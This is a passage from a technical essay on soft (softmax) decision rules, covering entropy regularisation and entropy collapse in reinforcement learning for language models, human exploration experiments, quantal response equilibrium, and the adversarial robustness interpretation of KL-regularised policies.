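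Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) studied the same effect experimentally in *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization*. Their first environment was a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. Even with the exact gradient, about 25% of random starting points led to the worse reward. Adding an entropy bonus and phasing it out during training reduced this to zero. Policies partway between the two solutions earned very little, so the algorithm had no upward path from the worse solution to the better one. More random policies sometimes reached the better reward, which created such a path.

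They then trained simulated walking robots, setting the randomness of the actions directly and removing it when measuring performance. On two robots, Hopper and Walker, policies trained with more randomness earned 2 to 8 times as much reward at the end of training as those trained with the least. On a third, HalfCheetah, the final results were similar at every level. Each average covers only five runs, but the difference between robots suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

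### Soft actor-critic

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known algorithm with a soft objective. One neural network, the critic, estimates the soft value of actions. Another, the actor, learns a random policy that maximises expected value plus entropy. The algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can keep learning from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy.

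Earlier methods needed a lot of experience and careful tuning. Haarnoja and colleagues reported the best results at the time on a range of continuous control tasks, with very similar performance across random seeds. But *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) lists three main ingredients: the separate actor and critic, the reuse of experience, and entropy maximisation. So we can't tell from the algorithm's success how much the soft objective contributed.

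Recent work on language models uses several methods to control randomness, including an entropy bonus. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests the bonus alongside methods that change the reward signal, ignore some parts of an answer, or penalise selected changes to the policy.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Developers now often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train language models to reason, with a program checking whether each answer is correct. The policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, its entropy tends to fall sharply, a pattern known as entropy collapse. The model then produces nearly the same answer on every attempt and has little chance of finding a better one.

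*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that this can happen even when several answers are correct. In a simplified model, two common training algorithms with small enough steps and no KL penalty eventually put all the probability on a single correct answer, and which one depends on chance. This happens because an answer that is already more likely comes up more often, receives more reward, and so becomes more likely still.

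In 2025, Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between entropy H and accuracy R as R = −a exp(H) + b, where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. Under this formula, accuracy rises as entropy falls, to a maximum of b − a at zero entropy.

They also proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Entropy falls most when training reinforces tokens that are already probable, which gives a high covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage (how much better than average it turned out). *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that Clip-Cov ignores the updates from a small number of these tokens, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies the penalty to only 0.02% of tokens.

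Another approach changes the limits on how far one update can move a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that limiting how far the probability can rise lowers entropy, while limiting how far it can fall raises entropy. Adjusting these limits can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

However, higher entropy doesn't reliably mean better reasoning. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with about 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that final accuracy didn't rise and fall with entropy. One method brought entropy close to zero early in training, yet models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a mathematics test. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 training steps, as its answers grew until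 they reached the length limit. Because almost every attempt then failed, the model had little reward signal to help it recover.

The best method also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Among the larger models, the one most accurate on a single attempt (77.2%) solved 92.6% of the problems when it had 64 attempts at each, while KL-Cov solved 94.0%. Diversity matters more if a program can check many answers and keep a correct one.

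*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports similar experiences. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated with no clear trend. In others, low entropy was a sign that the model had settled on good methods. The account recommends reading entropy alongside validation accuracy, which seems right given these results. Cui and colleagues' formula may accurately describe a particular way of training, but it can't be a general rule if models with almost no entropy differ so much in accuracy.

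### Does a KL penalty preserve diversity?

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Better exploration wouldn't change this, because such a policy maximises the objective. With a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, equally rewarded answers keep the same relative odds as in that model.

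Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem by three correct methods with probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, and fails 90% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β = 5. The optimal policy uses the three methods 57%, 28% and 9% of the time and fails the other 6%. The penalty therefore preserves the model's existing diversity of methods, but it also keeps some wrong answers. If the pretrained model had succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, the same penalty would limit its success rate to 13%.

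*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds, in both theory and experiment, that diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how capable the model was beforehand.

The direction of the divergence also matters. The usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(policy‖reference), strongly discourages answers that the reference model would rarely give. Forward KL, KL(reference‖policy), discourages the policy from dropping answers that the reference would give. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that methods based on reverse KL tend to settle on one kind of solution. The exact optimum in the example above doesn't do this, so with a fixed penalty the problem must come from training that fails to reach the optimum, or from a penalty too weak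 to matter.

More diversity doesn't always help here either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL gave better results than forward KL on mathematics with a small model, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy too high.

### Should a community spread its effort?

In 2022, Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit used softmax to argue for how the effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, should divide its efforts. In their view, its members too often talk as if everyone should work on the highest-ranked cause. They argue that this approach crowds too many people into one area, leaves nobody looking for better options, and lets small changes in the estimates cause disruptive changes of direction. They propose that the community as a whole should start at a high temperature, with substantial effort on many causes, and lower the temperature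 as it learns.

Several of these good reasons to spread effort don't depend on softness. Suppose three causes have values of 3, 2 and 0, and each produces its value times the square root of the share of people working on it. A hard maximiser that chooses the whole allocation puts 69% of people on the first cause, 31% on the second and nobody on the third. Softmax at β = 1 gives a similar split of 70%, 26% and 4%, but only by coincidence, because its formula doesn't account for diminishing returns. A maximiser can also account for the losses from changing direction.

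The same reply applies to exploration. In the problem with the unknown action, a maximiser that counts the value of information tries the action once if it has more than three choices left to make, and then always takes the better option. In an appendix on "enlightened argmax", Leech and Kulveit concede that perfectly coordinated people with all the relevant knowledge could get the same benefits by maximising. They defend softness on the practical ground that people can't do this calculation well, so they copy a few published rankings and follow them too literally.

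The exact calculation is infeasible in most realistic problems because the number of possible sequences of actions and observations grows exponentially. This justifies using an approximation, but not necessarily softmax. Softmax with a single temperature gives a thoroughly studied cause and a barely studied one the same share of effort if their estimated values are equal, although the community would learn much more from researching the second. Thompson sampling and K-learning are better models for a community in this position because they direct extra effort to options uncertain enough that they might turn out best.

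## Do people choose softly, alone and in games?

Softmax predicts that people make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more by them, and this can be tested. When people choose alone, the main difficulty is telling exploration from error. In games, one player's errors also change which action is best for the others.

### Four drifting slot machines

In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) asked 14 people in a brain scanner to choose repeatedly between four slot machines. Each machine gave between 1 and 100 points, scattered around an average that drifted from trial to trial, so people could learn about a machine's current value only by playing it. Each person had 300 trials, with 1.5 seconds for each choice.

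The researchers modelled learning with a Kalman filter, which moves the estimate for the chosen machine towards its latest payoff and tracks how uncertain every estimate is. They combined it with each of three choice rules: epsilon-greedy, softmax, and softmax with an uncertainty bonus, which makes a machine more attractive the less the person knows about it. The *Supplementary Methods* (2006) report how well each rule fits the 4,161 choices. The table's last column is a geometric mean calculated from the column before it.

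| choice rule | negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | average probability of the choice actually made |
|---|---|---|
| random choice | 5,768 | 25.0% |
| epsilon-greedy | 4,191 | 36.5% |
| softmax | 3,972 | 38.5% |
| softmax with uncertainty bonus | 3,972 | 38.5% |

Epsilon-greedy and softmax have the same number of parameters here, so a gap of 219 is overwhelming evidence for softmax. Softmax predicts any single choice only slightly better, though. The fitted β averaged 0.112 per point, so people were about three times as likely to choose one machine as another whose estimate was ten points lower.

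The fitted uncertainty bonus was practically zero, and Daw and colleagues concluded that people explore at random, guided by value but not by what they could learn. This conclusion is less secure because the model fits best if people believe that the averages drift about 18 times as fast as they did. With that belief, a person's estimate of a machine's average is almost exactly its last payoff, whereas an ideal learner who kept playing one machine would move their estimate only about halfway towards each new payoff.

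People may also like to repeat their last choice. This habit would hide any attraction to uncertain machines, because the machine people have just played is the one they are least uncertain about. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the uncertainty bonus was negative for 8 of the 14, and they suggest in the *Supplementary Methods* that it reflected dependence between successive choices. In a later experiment with 31 men and a similar task, *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* found that the best model combined softmax's random exploration with a tendency to repeat choices and an attraction to uncertain options.

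The brain scans are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Daw and colleagues labelled 1,515 choices exploratory because the person didn't take the machine with the highest estimate. They found more activity during these choices in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and in the intraparietal sulcus, further back. But *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* found that magnetic stimulation of the frontopolar cortex affected how much people sought information, not how randomly they chose. The frontopolar activity may therefore reflect information seeking, for which Daw and colleagues found no evidence in behaviour.

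### More randomness when more choices remain

People play slot machines that pay well more often and so know them better, which makes it hard to separate an interest in uncertain options from an interest in reward. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, designed the horizon task to remove this confound. A person plays many short games, each with two new slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, and the person then has either one free choice or six. The analysis uses only the first free choice, because at that point people in both conditions have the same information and differ only in how many choices remain.

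In some games, the person sees each machine twice in the dictated plays. Neither machine then offers more information, so choosing the one with the lower average payoff is a sign of randomness. In other games, the person sees one machine once and the other three times, and choosing the one seen once is a sign of information seeking, or directed exploration. People make both kinds of choice more often when six choices remain. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, found the same pattern in 65 students.

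A softmax rule with one fixed β can't explain this, because the payoffs people have seen are the same. Random choices are more useful when there is time to benefit from what they reveal, so the result suggests that people adjust how randomly they choose. But the best first choice is also harder to work out when five more will follow, so people may just be making larger errors.

Wang and Wilson also tested whether the students' choices are really random. They repeated each game several minutes later, with the same dictated plays and payoffs, without telling the students. Suppose a student picks the lower machine 30% of the time. If the noise is new each time, the two choices should differ in 42% of repeated games (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If the noise comes entirely from details of the game that the model omits, the student should make the same choice both times. The students did sometimes change their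 choices, but less often than they would if the noise were entirely new each time.

According to their model, at least 14% of the variability came from the game itself (95% interval 5% to 29%). In simulations, the method underestimated this repeatable component by about 32%. If the same bias applies to the real data, the component's share is closer to 26%. The rest is only an upper limit on true randomness, because where people look, or what they remember from earlier games, could also change their choices.

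Both kinds of noise grew by about the same factor when more choices remained. In this model, doubling all the noise has the same effect on choice as halving the weights on reward and every other influence. Wang and Wilson therefore suggest that people may explore by responding less to reward, without generating extra noise.

How randomly people choose also depends on how much they know. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* describes earlier evidence that the difference in uncertainty between two options drives directed exploration, while their total uncertainty drives random exploration. Thompson sampling also chooses more randomly as total uncertainty grows. If one machine seems four points better than another, Thompson sampling chooses it 76% of the time when both estimates have a standard deviation of 4, but only 64% of the time when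 both have a standard deviation of 8. Softmax with a fixed β gives the same probability in both cases.

### Noise in learning

In 2019, Charles Findling and colleagues proposed that much of this apparent randomness comes from imprecise learning, before people choose. Suppose a person values a machine at 50 points, receives 70, and should raise the estimate to 60. The new estimate might instead be 57 or 64, and the errors tend to be larger when the payoff is more surprising. Researchers can distinguish learning errors from the noise in a softmax choice because a learning error lasts until the person learns more about the machine, whereas softmax noise is new on every trial.

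Findling and colleagues found that learning noise explained most choices in which people didn't take the option with the higher estimated value. The size of this noise from trial to trial also correlated with activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and with pupil dilation. On this view, most apparent exploration is a side effect of limited precision.

A hard maximiser with imprecise estimates can look like a soft maximiser. If one machine is ten points better than another, and the estimate of each machine's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8, a person who always takes the higher estimate gets the better machine 81% of the time. A researcher who fits softmax to these choices would find a β of about 0.15, although the person never chooses at random.

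Choice noise can rise while learning noise falls. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* describes a volatile condition in which people chose more variably but learned more precisely than in the other conditions. A single temperature fitted to all their errors would combine these changes and could hide both.

### What a fitted temperature can show

If a softmax model leaves out something that influences a person's choices, the fitted temperature absorbs its effect. Suppose a person chooses by softmax with β = 0.2 but also treats the last-chosen machine as if it were worth ten points more. One machine is actually worth ten points more than the other, and the person is equally likely to have last played either. The person chooses the better machine 98% of the time after playing it and 50% of the time after playing the other, an average of 74%. A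 researcher who ignores the habit would estimate β at 0.105, about half its true value.

*Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning changes with age, reports that β is one of the model parameters that differ most consistently between age groups. Researchers have traditionally read β as a measure of exploration, but the review points out that it may also measure noise in decisions, and that the two are sometimes hard to distinguish. A difference in estimated β could mean that one group explores more, has a stronger habit, or fits the learning model less well.

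Response times can help. In a drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold. If the evidence grows in proportion to the difference in value, the choices follow softmax exactly, with

β = 2 × threshold × strength of the value signal / variance of the noise.

A lower threshold and a weaker value signal both reduce β, but a lower threshold makes people choose faster and a weaker signal makes them choose more slowly. Wang and Wilson report from earlier work with this model that most of the extra randomness in longer games comes from a lower signal-to-noise ratio. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* attributes older adults' lower random exploration to the threshold instead.

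Changes in β are most informative when an experiment varies only one condition. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults chose more randomly in a volatile environment than in a stable one, as an optimal learning agent would, and collected more rewards as a result. Anxiety impaired this adjustment. However, participants didn't adjust their learning rates as predicted, so the agent matched only part of their behaviour.

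### Policy compression

The psychologists Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman developed a theory of choice errors called policy compression. It assumes that a person can see which situation they are in but can use only a limited amount of information about it when choosing an action. This is the same problem as in rational inattention, so the reference policy is again the person's own average behaviour.

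The person should therefore neglect actions that are rarely useful, as the commuter neglected the tunnel. Suppose a person sees three pictures equally often, one at a time, and must press the left key for two of them and the right key for the third. A correct press is worth 1 and a wrong press is worth 0. The table shows the probability of a correct press.

| β | uniform default, any picture | policy compression, left-key pictures | policy compression, right-key picture |
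|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 74% |
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 31% |

As β falls under policy compression, accuracy drops sharply for the right-key picture but barely changes for the left-key pictures. Below β = 0.69, the person always presses left.

In experiments published in 2024, Lai and Gershman found that people favoured actions that were useful in many situations, and that this bias grew when they had more to remember. Time pressure also made their policies simpler and more biased. The results support a softmax with a learned default over one with a uniform default. They don't show that the brain is literally limited to some number of nats. A habit of pressing common keys could also cause some of the same errors, although models without compression fitted these data less well.

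### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which replaces the best response with a soft one. In the usual logit version, player i chooses action a with probability

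σᵢ(a) = exp(β Uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(β Uᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ)), summed over the player's actions b.

Here Uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) is player i's expected payoff from a, given the other players' actual choice probabilities. Players make errors when they act but know how often others do, so everyone's probabilities must satisfy these equations at the same time. As β grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

An asymmetric version of matching pennies shows the difference. The row player chooses top or bottom, and the column player chooses left or right. The table gives the row player's payoff in dollars, then the column player's.

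| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 3.20, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| bottom | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.40 |

In the symmetric version, the row player's payoff of 3.20 is replaced by 0.80, and both players should choose each action half of the time. Surprisingly, raising that payoff to 3.20 doesn't change the row player's Nash strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, the row player must mix so that the column player has no reason to prefer either side, and the column player's payoffs haven't changed. The column player must adjust instead, choosing left only 12.5% of the time so that top and bottom are equally good for the row player.

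When the players are soft, the row player instead chooses top more than half of the time for every finite β above zero, and the column player chooses left between 12.5% and 50% of the time. If the row player chose top exactly half of the time, left and right would be equally good for the column player, who would choose each half of the time. Top would then be worth 1.80 on average and bottom only 0.60, so a soft row player would choose top more than half of the time, which contradicts the assumption. If the row player chose top less than half of the time, the column player would favour left, which would make top even better and lead to the same contradiction.

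| β (per dollar) | row player chooses top | column player chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 45% |
| 3 | 85% | 30% |
| 10 | 71% | 15% |
| infinity (Nash) | 50% | 12.5% |

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported an experiment with these payoffs in 2001, in which people played only once. In it, 96% of row players chose top and 16% of column players chose left. In the symmetric game, both figures were 48%. When 0.44 replaced the 3.20 payoff, 8% chose top and 80% chose left, compared with Nash predictions of 50% and 91%. QRE predicts the direction of both departures from Nash equilibrium.

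The model predicts their size less well. With one β for both players and payoffs measured in money, the predicted probability of top never rises above about 85%, and at that point the column player is still predicted to choose left 30% of the time. The assumption of correct beliefs may be the problem, because people who play once have had no chance to learn what others do.

Level-k models, a rival family of theories, drop this assumption. In one such model, the row player expects the column player to choose at random, and the column player anticipates this. With soft responses at β = 4, the model predicts 99% for top and 17% for left, much closer to the data. But with the same β, it predicts 33% and 63% in the game with 0.44, where the actual figures were 8% and 80%, so neither theory explains all three games with one temperature.

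### Can the concept fit anything?

In 2008, Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok raised a more basic objection. The general form of QRE allows errors from many distributions other than the Gumbel. They proved that, even with substantial restrictions on these errors, QRE can fit any pattern of choices in any single game of this kind, so a good fit is no evidence for it.

For example, in the game with the $3.20 payoff, the argument above rules out soft row players choosing top only 20% of the time while soft column players split evenly. But if row players overrate bottom by $1.30 in 80% of plays and underrate it by $5.20 in the other 20%, their errors average zero, yet bottom seems better than top exactly 80% of the time. If column players overrate right by $0.30 half of the time and underrate it by the same amount otherwise, they split evenly, and the pattern is an equilibrium.

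One reply is to restrict the errors further. If the errors on both actions are independent and come from the same distribution, as in the logit version, the better action must be more probable. The model then predicts that row players choose top more than half of the time, which an experiment could refute. Another reply is to require the same errors in different games. With the errors described earlier, row players would also choose top 20% of the time in the symmetric game, but Goeree and Holt found 48%.

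These restrictions make the theory testable, and some of its predictions fail. In the logit version, multiplying every payoff by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant, so players should become more precise when the stakes rise. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this in 2000 with asymmetric games and found little support for this prediction. Allowing β to differ between players improved the model's fit.

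People still choose softly when the stakes are high, however. In 2022, Bouke Klein Teeselink and colleagues found that a sequential version of QRE describes contestants on the television game show *The Price Is Right* well. In this model, contestants allow for the errors they may make later and value the future by its average payoff, without an entropy bonus.

A larger test suggests that β also depends on the game. In 2025, Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues published an analysis of more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 two-player games. A neural network trained on these choices predicted them better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. The researchers built a simpler model to find out why, and found that people's ability to respond well and their reasoning about others both depended on the game's complexity. A temperature estimated in an easy game may therefore predict choices poorly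 in a hard one, even for the same person and stakes.

### Inferring choices from house prices

In many markets, researchers can see prices but not the individual decisions behind them. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) extends a framework for this problem that Scharfenaker and Foley introduced in 2017. The framework assumes that people respond softly to a market's rate of return and that their decisions also affect that rate. For example, when more people enter a profitable market, profits tend to fall. Researchers find the highest-entropy distribution of returns consistent with this feedback and the observed average, then infer how people probably acted.

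Evans and Prokopenko add a reference policy, which they interpret as people's prior beliefs, and a KL penalty for departing from it. With a uniform prior, their model reduces to the original one. They apply it to decisions to buy and sell houses in Greater Sydney, where the prior lets them separate the effect of past beliefs from the response to current returns. Decisions in one period can become the prior for the next, so the model can also track changes in belief.

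This application assumes soft choice and doesn't test it, since nobody observed the choices. The prior is also hard to identify from a single period. Suppose the value of buying rather than selling is x − μ, where x is the return and μ is a benchmark that people expect. The log-odds of buying are then

log(prior odds of buying) + β(x − μ).

Researchers can estimate β from how strongly decisions respond to returns, but this response alone can't distinguish a stronger prior towards buying from a lower benchmark μ, because both have exactly the same effect on decisions. At β = 1, raising the prior probability of buying from 50% to 73% is equivalent to lowering μ by 1. Using decisions from an earlier period as the prior separates the two, but only if people carry those decisions forward as their default.

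## How much robustness does a soft policy buy?

When an agent's rewards are correct, softness only loses value, 0.36 per choice in the three-action example at β = 1. If the rewards may be wrong, softness also gives some protection. Maximising expected reward minus a KL penalty is the same problem as playing against an imagined adversary who can change the rewards but incurs a penalty for doing so. This equivalence gives an exact but narrow guarantee.

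### The imagined adversary

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) derives the adversarial game for a single decision. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends it to MDPs and works out which reward changes the agent is protected against.

The agent first commits to a policy π. The adversary, knowing π, deducts an amount c(a) from the reward of each action, where a negative c(a) is an increase. The adversary tries to minimise the agent's expected reward plus a price that it pays to the agent:

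price = (1/β) [Σ π₀(a) exp(β c(a)) − 1].

Large deductions are exponentially expensive, while increases earn the adversary a refund of at most 1/β in total.

Raising c(a) by a tiny amount lowers the agent's expected reward at a rate of π(a) and raises the price at a rate of π₀(a) exp(β c(a)). The adversary does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

c(a) = (1/β) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The adversary therefore lowers the reward of any action that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the rewards of actions that it takes less often. With these deductions the price comes to zero, and the average deduction is Σ π(a) c(a) = (1/β) KL(π‖π₀). The agent is left with

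E[Q] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀),

which is exactly what a soft maximiser maximises. The relation between the KL penalty and the exponential price is an example of convex duality, in which each of two functions determines the other. (Ortega and Lee scale the price differently, which shifts all the deductions by the same constant and doesn't affect the policy. At β = 1 the constant is zero.)

### The worst case for three actions

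For the actions worth 3, 2 and 0, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each action a probability of one third, the softmax policy takes the best action with probability 0.705. This is 2.12 times the reference probability, so the adversary deducts log 2.12 = 0.75 from that action's reward. By the same formula, the adversary adds 0.25 to the second action's reward and 2.25 to the third's. All three actions are then worth 2.25, which is the free energy.

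Ortega and Lee prove that when the agent's policy is optimal, the adversary's best move makes the agent indifferent in this way. If one action were still better than the others, the agent could gain by taking it more often. Nash equilibria have the same property, as in matching pennies. The adversary also has a best move against a suboptimal policy, but that move doesn't make the actions equally good. Against uniform choice, for example, the adversary's best move is to leave the rewards at 3, 2 and 0.

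Brekelmans and colleagues show that we can replace the price with a limit on what the adversary may do:

Σ π₀(a) exp(β c(a)) ≤ 1.

Under any change within this limit, a policy π still earns at least E[Q] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀). To prove this, we apply the free energy formula to the deductions c instead of the values Q. For every policy, E[c] − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) is at most (1/β) log Σ π₀(a) exp(β c(a)), which is at most zero under the limit. The average deduction is therefore at most (1/β) KL(π‖π₀).

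The softmax policy in the example is thus guaranteed at least 2.25. Always taking the action worth 3 has a divergence of log 3 = 1.10 from the reference, so its worst case is 1.90. Uniform choice has no divergence, so its worst case is its ordinary value of 1.67. No policy has a better worst case, because softmax maximises this quantity. Compared with hard maximisation, the value of softmax is 0.36 lower if the rewards are right and 0.35 higher in the worst case.

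However, the two policies have different worst cases. If the rewards change by −0.75, +0.25 and +2.25, a hard maximiser that still takes the first action also gets 2.25. It does worse only when the change targets its chosen action. To reduce its reward to 1.90, the adversary must lower the reward of that action by almost 1.10, which the limit allows only if the rewards of the other two rise enormously.

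If an agent can assign probabilities to the possible errors, it can average each action's reward over them and always take the action with the highest average. No random policy does better on average. The duality therefore supports a soft policy only for an agent that cares about the worst case, and only if the adversary's limit reasonably describes what could go wrong.

### Which errors the guarantee covers

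Under this limit, the adversary must offset deductions from some rewards with increases to others. Even if every other reward rises without bound, the deduction from the reward for action a must stay below (1/β) log(1/π₀(a)). A lower β allows larger deductions, as the table shows for the three-action example.

| β | largest deduction from one action | soft policy, rewards right | soft policy, worst case | hard maximiser, worst case |
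|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.99 | 1.82 | 1.74 | −7.99 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.64 | 2.25 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 2.99 | 2.78 | 2.78 |

Softness adds only about 0.001 to the worst case at β = 5 and almost ten at β = 0.1. But at β = 0.1, the reward changes it protects against are much larger than any difference between the original rewards.

The limit also depends on the reference policy. The guarantee allows a large deduction from the reward of an action the agent rarely takes by default, but none from that of an action it always takes by default. If the default is the earlier habit of taking the worthless action 80% of the time, the worst case at β = 1 lowers the rewards of the better actions by 1.73 and 0.73 and raises that of the worthless one by 1.27. Soft choice therefore protects the agent if it overestimates the value of departing from its default, but not if the default is worse than it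 seems.

Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the limit implies that Σ π₀(a) c(a) is at most zero, so permitted changes never lower the reference policy's average reward. If every reward is even 0.01 lower than the agent thought, the guarantee no longer applies in full. Brekelmans and colleagues plot the permitted changes for two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. At β = 0.1 the boundary is almost a straight line, because the condition on the reference policy's average is nearly the only one left. As β grows, the permitted region approaches a rectangle in which no reward can fall.

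Outside the limit, the guarantee weakens gradually. By the same proof, any change lowers the guaranteed value by at most (1/β) log Σ π₀(a) exp(β c(a)). Suppose the action that seems worth 3 is really worth 1, and the agent is right about the others. At β = 1, the guarantee falls from 2.25 to 1.11, and the softmax policy actually gets 1.22.

The guarantee gives almost no protection against large errors. Suppose the best-looking action actually leads to a disaster with value −100. The softmax agent at β = 1 takes it 70.5% of the time and gets about −70 on average. The limit would allow a deduction of 103 only if β were below about 0.011, and even then the agent would take the disastrous action a third of the time.

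### Errors that repeat

Brekelmans and colleagues apply the limit separately in each state of an MDP. The worst deduction from an action is then Q(s,a) − V(s), the action's soft value minus the state's. This leaves every action in a state worth V(s), so the agent is indifferent between them.

At each step, the agent can work for a reward of 1 or rest for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a uniform default, it works 73% of the time and earns a discounted reward of 7.31. In the worst case, the adversary lowers the reward for work by 0.38 and raises the reward for rest by 0.62 at every step, which reduces the agent's total to 6.20. An agent that always works gets 10 if the rewards are right, but only 3.07 in its own worst case. Both the loss from softness and the protection it gives build up over time.

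Brekelmans and colleagues show the same pattern in a grid world, where an agent gets 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 whenever it steps into water. When the agent is next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A lower β lets the agent withstand a stronger adversary but reduces the total reward it is guaranteed.

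With a KL penalty applied in each state, the set of permitted changes depends only on β and the reference policy. The agent's policy determines which change in that set is worst. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, instead limit the average size of the changes over the states the agent visits, so the set depends on the agent's policy. The adversary can make large changes in some states if it makes smaller ones in others, and changes in states the agent never reaches don't count towards the limit.

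### Does more softness mean more robustness?

Plots in an appendix to the same paper show, surprisingly, that a higher temperature shrinks the set of reward functions against which the agent is robust. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this to using an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. The two give the same policy when the default policy is uniform, but different robustness guarantees.

With an entropy bonus, the limit becomes Σ exp(β c(a)) ≤ 1, without the reference probabilities. Each term must then be below 1, so every reward has to rise. In the three-action example at β = 1, the worst case raises the rewards by 0.35, 1.35 and 3.35, and the agent gets 3.35. The original rewards therefore fall outside the set, and Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the agent isn't robust in this sense to the rewards it was trained on.

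At β = 0.1 the guaranteed value is 12.73, but the worst case now raises the rewards by 9.73, 10.73 and 12.73. The set shrinks as the temperature rises because the guaranteed value increases.

Subtracting (log 3)/β from every reward turns this guarantee into the one for a KL penalty. At β = 1, 3.35 becomes 2.25. The set now includes the original rewards, and it grows as β falls. Brekelmans and colleagues conclude that, as one would expect, more regularisation makes a policy more robust. A second plot in Eysenbach and Levine's appendix, which shows all the sets that contain a given reward function, already matches theirs.

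I think Brekelmans and colleagues are right about the size of the set, but a larger set doesn't mean better performance under a particular error, because the guaranteed value also falls. Suppose again that the action that seems worth 3 is really worth 1. The agent then gets 1.00 with uniform choice, 1.06 at β = 0.1, 1.22 at β = 1, 1.01 at β = 5 and 1.00 with hard maximisation. Some softness helps here, but too much removes the benefit. Eysenbach and Levine make the related point that an agent may have to do nothing to be robust to everything.

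### Starting from the errors

According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Hisham Husain, Kamil Ciosek and Ryota Tomioka showed in 2021 that any convex regulariser makes a policy robust to some reward changes. They expressed the worst-case changes in terms of state values but didn't work out the full set of changes the policy is robust to. For the optimal policy, these worst-case changes match those derived from its action probabilities.

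Robustness of this kind doesn't require randomness. Brekelmans and colleagues work through an example with a penalty based on squared probabilities, like the one behind sparsemax, for actions worth 1.1 and 0.8 at β = 10. The optimal policy always takes the first action, yet it has a guaranteed value of 1.05 over its own set of reward changes. The adversary lowers the first reward to 1.05 and raises the second to 0.95, so the agent isn't indifferent between them.

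Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor worked in the opposite direction in 2021, deriving the penalty from a set of errors. Brekelmans and colleagues report that the set Derman's group pairs with a KL penalty has a separate limit for each action, equal to the worst-case deduction. In the three-action example, the first reward may fall by at most 0.75, while the others must rise by at least 0.25 and 2.25. This set has the same worst case but is smaller, because the adversary can't trade a larger deduction from one action for a larger increase elsewhere. It also depends on the policy, which determines each limit.

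A designer may instead have a list of reward functions, any of which could be correct. Eysenbach and Levine look for a stand-in reward function whose protected set contains the whole list, then find the soft policy for it. They tested this on ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five possible reward functions. On average, the method achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for uniform choice and 56% for always taking the arm with the highest minimum reward. The method did well because they chose the stand-in to fit the errors. Adding an entropy bonus to whatever reward function is available doesn't do this.

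### When the environment changes

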